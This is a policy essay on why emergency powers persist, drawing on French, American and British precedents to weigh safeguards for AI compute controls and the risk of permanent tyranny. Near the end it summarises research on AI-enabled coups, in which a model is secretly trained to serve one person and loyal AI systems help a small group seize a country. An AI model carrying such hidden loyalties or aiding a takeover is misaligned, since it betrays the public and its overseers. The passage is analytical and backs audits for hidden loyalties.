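On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war. The law let police search homes without a judge's approval and let the interior minister confine people to their homes. Parliament extended the emergency six times, until 1 November 2017.

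Within weeks, the authorities were using these powers for other purposes. They put at least 24 climate activists under house arrest to keep them away from protests at the Paris climate conference. Human Rights Watch reported in February 2016 that some 3,300 searches had led to only five terrorism investigations. The police also found weapons, and some raids may have disrupted plots without leading to a terrorism case. But in July a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the emergency had done little for security and that its effect had quickly faded.

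Two days before the emergency ended, President Macron signed a counterterrorism law that kept milder versions of several emergency powers. Police now needed a judge's approval to search a home, and the minister could confine a suspect to a town but no longer to a house. The law also let officials close places of worship and set up security zones around events. These four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them by seven months and then made them permanent in July 2021.

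France's experience fits Higgs's theory well, since the country gave up the harshest powers but kept more than it had before the attacks. Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that they would expect a sensible legislature to make corrections like adding a judge.

### What made powers last

Britain's wartime identity register is the closest of these precedents to a register of chips. From 1939 every resident had to carry an identity card, and the government used the register for three purposes, including conscription and rationing. Thirty-nine government agencies were using it by 1950. That December a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the judges criticised the police for using a wartime power in peacetime. The government abolished the cards in 1952.

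| Power | Public knowledge | Expiry date | Court review | Who wanted to keep it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk telephone records, 2001–2015 | Secret until 2013 | Yes, from 2006 | In secret, then in open court | The NSA | Congress banned it |
| Narrower telephone records, 2015–2019 | Public | Yes | Mostly in secret | Few people by the end | The NSA shut it down |
| Section 702, from 2008 | Partly secret | Yes | Mostly in secret | Intelligence agencies | Lapsed, but collection continues |
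| French emergency powers, 2015–2017 | Public | Yes | In open court | Police and ministers | Milder versions became permanent |
| British identity cards, 1939–1952 | Public | No fixed date | In open court | Many government agencies | The government abolished them |

Five well-known cases cannot prove which of these conditions matters most. Secrecy clearly delayed the end of bulk collection, because nobody outside the government could challenge the collection effectively before the leak. Whether an agency finds a power useful seems to matter more than whether the power has an expiry date. Congress set expiry dates for both telephone records collection and Section 702, but the NSA abandoned the telephone records collection, while its allies are fighting to keep Section 702.

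When legislators create an agency to exercise a new power, its staff have a reason to defend that power because their jobs depend on it. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) two months after the 2001 attacks, and it still runs airport security. From 2006 until July 2025, it made most passengers take off their shoes because one man had tried to blow up an aircraft with a shoe bomb in 2001. The NSA, by contrast, could stop collecting telephone records and continue its other work. If legislators want to be able to end chip monitoring, they should probably assign it to an existing office rather than create an agency that does nothing else.

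It also matters whether the emergency has a recognisable end. *Holmes on Emergencies* discusses the idea that courts can end an emergency measure after the fact. The Supreme Court applied a similar idea in 1924 to First World War rent controls, holding that a law justified by an emergency may lapse once the emergency is over. But a judge can more easily tell that a war has ended than that terrorists or dangerous AI models are no longer a threat.

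### Which safeguards would work for compute

Sastry and colleagues want governments to review compute controls periodically. Such reviews have a poor record when officials can ignore them without consequence. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had access to secret files when it advised the government to end bulk collection, but a year later the government still had not followed that advice. A review works better if the power ends unless the legislature votes to keep it.

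Frequent renewal votes make an emergency power more likely to end, even if legislators usually vote to keep it. Suppose each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others. A power that must be renewed every two years has a 35% chance of lasting twenty years, compared with 66% for one renewed every five years. The American proposals differ greatly in how long their measures would last without a new vote. Suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act would last 45 days at first, but shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no time limit, and Sanders's moratorium would continue until Congress passed a law ending it.

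Expiry dates can also end a power that is still needed. Section 702 lapsed after a quarrel over an appointment, and a limit on training could lapse for an equally irrelevant reason while the danger was just as great. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date because its halt might have to last for decades. A sensible compromise would be to keep the register of large sites without an end date and make the powers over customers expire every two years, because those powers affect far more people. Legislators would also have to limit how long existing orders stay valid after a power expires, or its use could continue for months, as it has under Section 702.

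Court review has worked mainly when somebody outside the government could bring a case. The secret court accepted the government's reading of Section 215, while an open appeals court rejected it. Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, argue that judges are less able to correct political failures during emergencies than in normal times. That may be true in the first weeks, but bulk collection had gone on for more than thirteen years when the appeals court ruled. Compute customers therefore need to learn, after a delay if necessary, when officials have asked for their records, so that they can sue.

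Promises about how officials will use data are weak safeguards. In 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau helped the army locate Japanese American neighbourhoods. Singapore's government said it would use data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing programme only for contact tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that police could obtain it for criminal investigations.

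Technical limits did better in the same pandemic. Britain's main contact-tracing app kept the list of encounters on each person's phone, so the police had no central list to request. The government closed the app in 2023. This supports the argument for verification devices that reveal only whether a company kept the rules, but nobody has tested such a device against a government that wants to learn more.

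One advantage of building monitoring into chips is that it can be phased out. If a law requiring a monitoring component expires, manufacturers can leave it out of new chips, and most of the old ones will be obsolete within a few years. A database can stay in use much longer because it is easy to copy and officials can find new uses for it.

The American government has so far dropped controls on AI chips and models as easily as it imposed them. It never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and it lifted the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models in less than three weeks. Companies that lost sales or customers had a strong reason to fight these measures. Licences for frontier models might last longer, because the largest developers could come to value them for keeping out competitors.

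### Permanent totalitarian rule

In the worst case, a government would use its emergency powers to make sure nobody could ever take them away. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe to include the "permanent blighting of our future potential" as well as extinction, so an oppressive world government that never ended could qualify. By that standard, a policy that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by two would do more harm than good.

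In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan examined how a totalitarian regime might survive. Past totalitarian states did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China changed after leaders died and their successors lost faith in the system. Comparison with freer and richer countries also weakened them. Caplan feared that technology could remove some of these weaknesses. Better surveillance would expose dissenters, genetic screening could select for obedience, and longer lives would delay the succession of new leaders. Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare theirs with or escape to.

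Caplan guessed that a worldwide totalitarian government had a 5% chance of arising within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if only one country remained. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that a treaty between independent countries is much safer than a single world authority, even if both enforce the same limit on training. The veto that MIRI's draft gives the United States and China makes cheating easier, but it would also make it harder for either country to use the inspectorate to rule the world.

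In a 2021 article for the BBC, Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, used the term "stomp reflex" for leaders' tendency to respond to a threat by seizing emergency powers. He argued that ordinary people usually behave sensibly in disasters, while leaders wrongly expect panic and tighten their control. In his view, governments should trust the public more and involve citizens in decisions about catastrophic risks.

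There is some evidence that stronger emergency powers do not save lives. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. Those countries may differ in other ways, so the powers may not have caused the extra deaths. Most democracies had lifted their COVID-19 lockdowns by 2022, so Kemp's reflex has limits.

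### Tyranny without compute controls

Supporters of compute controls answer that uncontrolled AI could lead to tyranny too. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In 1989 East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people, one for every 180 residents, and it also had a large network of informants. Any of these people might leak secrets, refuse an order or change sides. AI systems could do much of the same work without refusing, and they would cost far less.

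Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe how a head of state or a company's leaders might take over a country with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers might also train a model to secretly serve one person, and that loyalty could remain after the army or civil service adopted the model. A small group could gain an overwhelming advantage by keeping the most capable models to itself. The researchers recommend that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties and that no single group have exclusive access to the strongest ones.

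This is a good reason to watch the largest computing sites, since a secret project to build such a model would need one, but a poor reason to watch customers who rent a few chips. It also counts against any scheme that exempts the government running it. If officials can inspect or shut down every company's data centres while nobody inspects the government's own, the controls remove potential rivals and leave the most dangerous candidate for a takeover unchecked.

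Two features from earlier proposals would reduce both dangers. Buterin's emergency pause would need signatures from three separate bodies and stop military chips as well as civilian ones. An international inspectorate could check governments' own data centres as well as companies'. Armed forces would resist both ideas most strongly, and after a deadly accident they would probably ask for more computing power to defend the country. A legislature that wants these protections would therefore do better to write them into law before it needs the controls.
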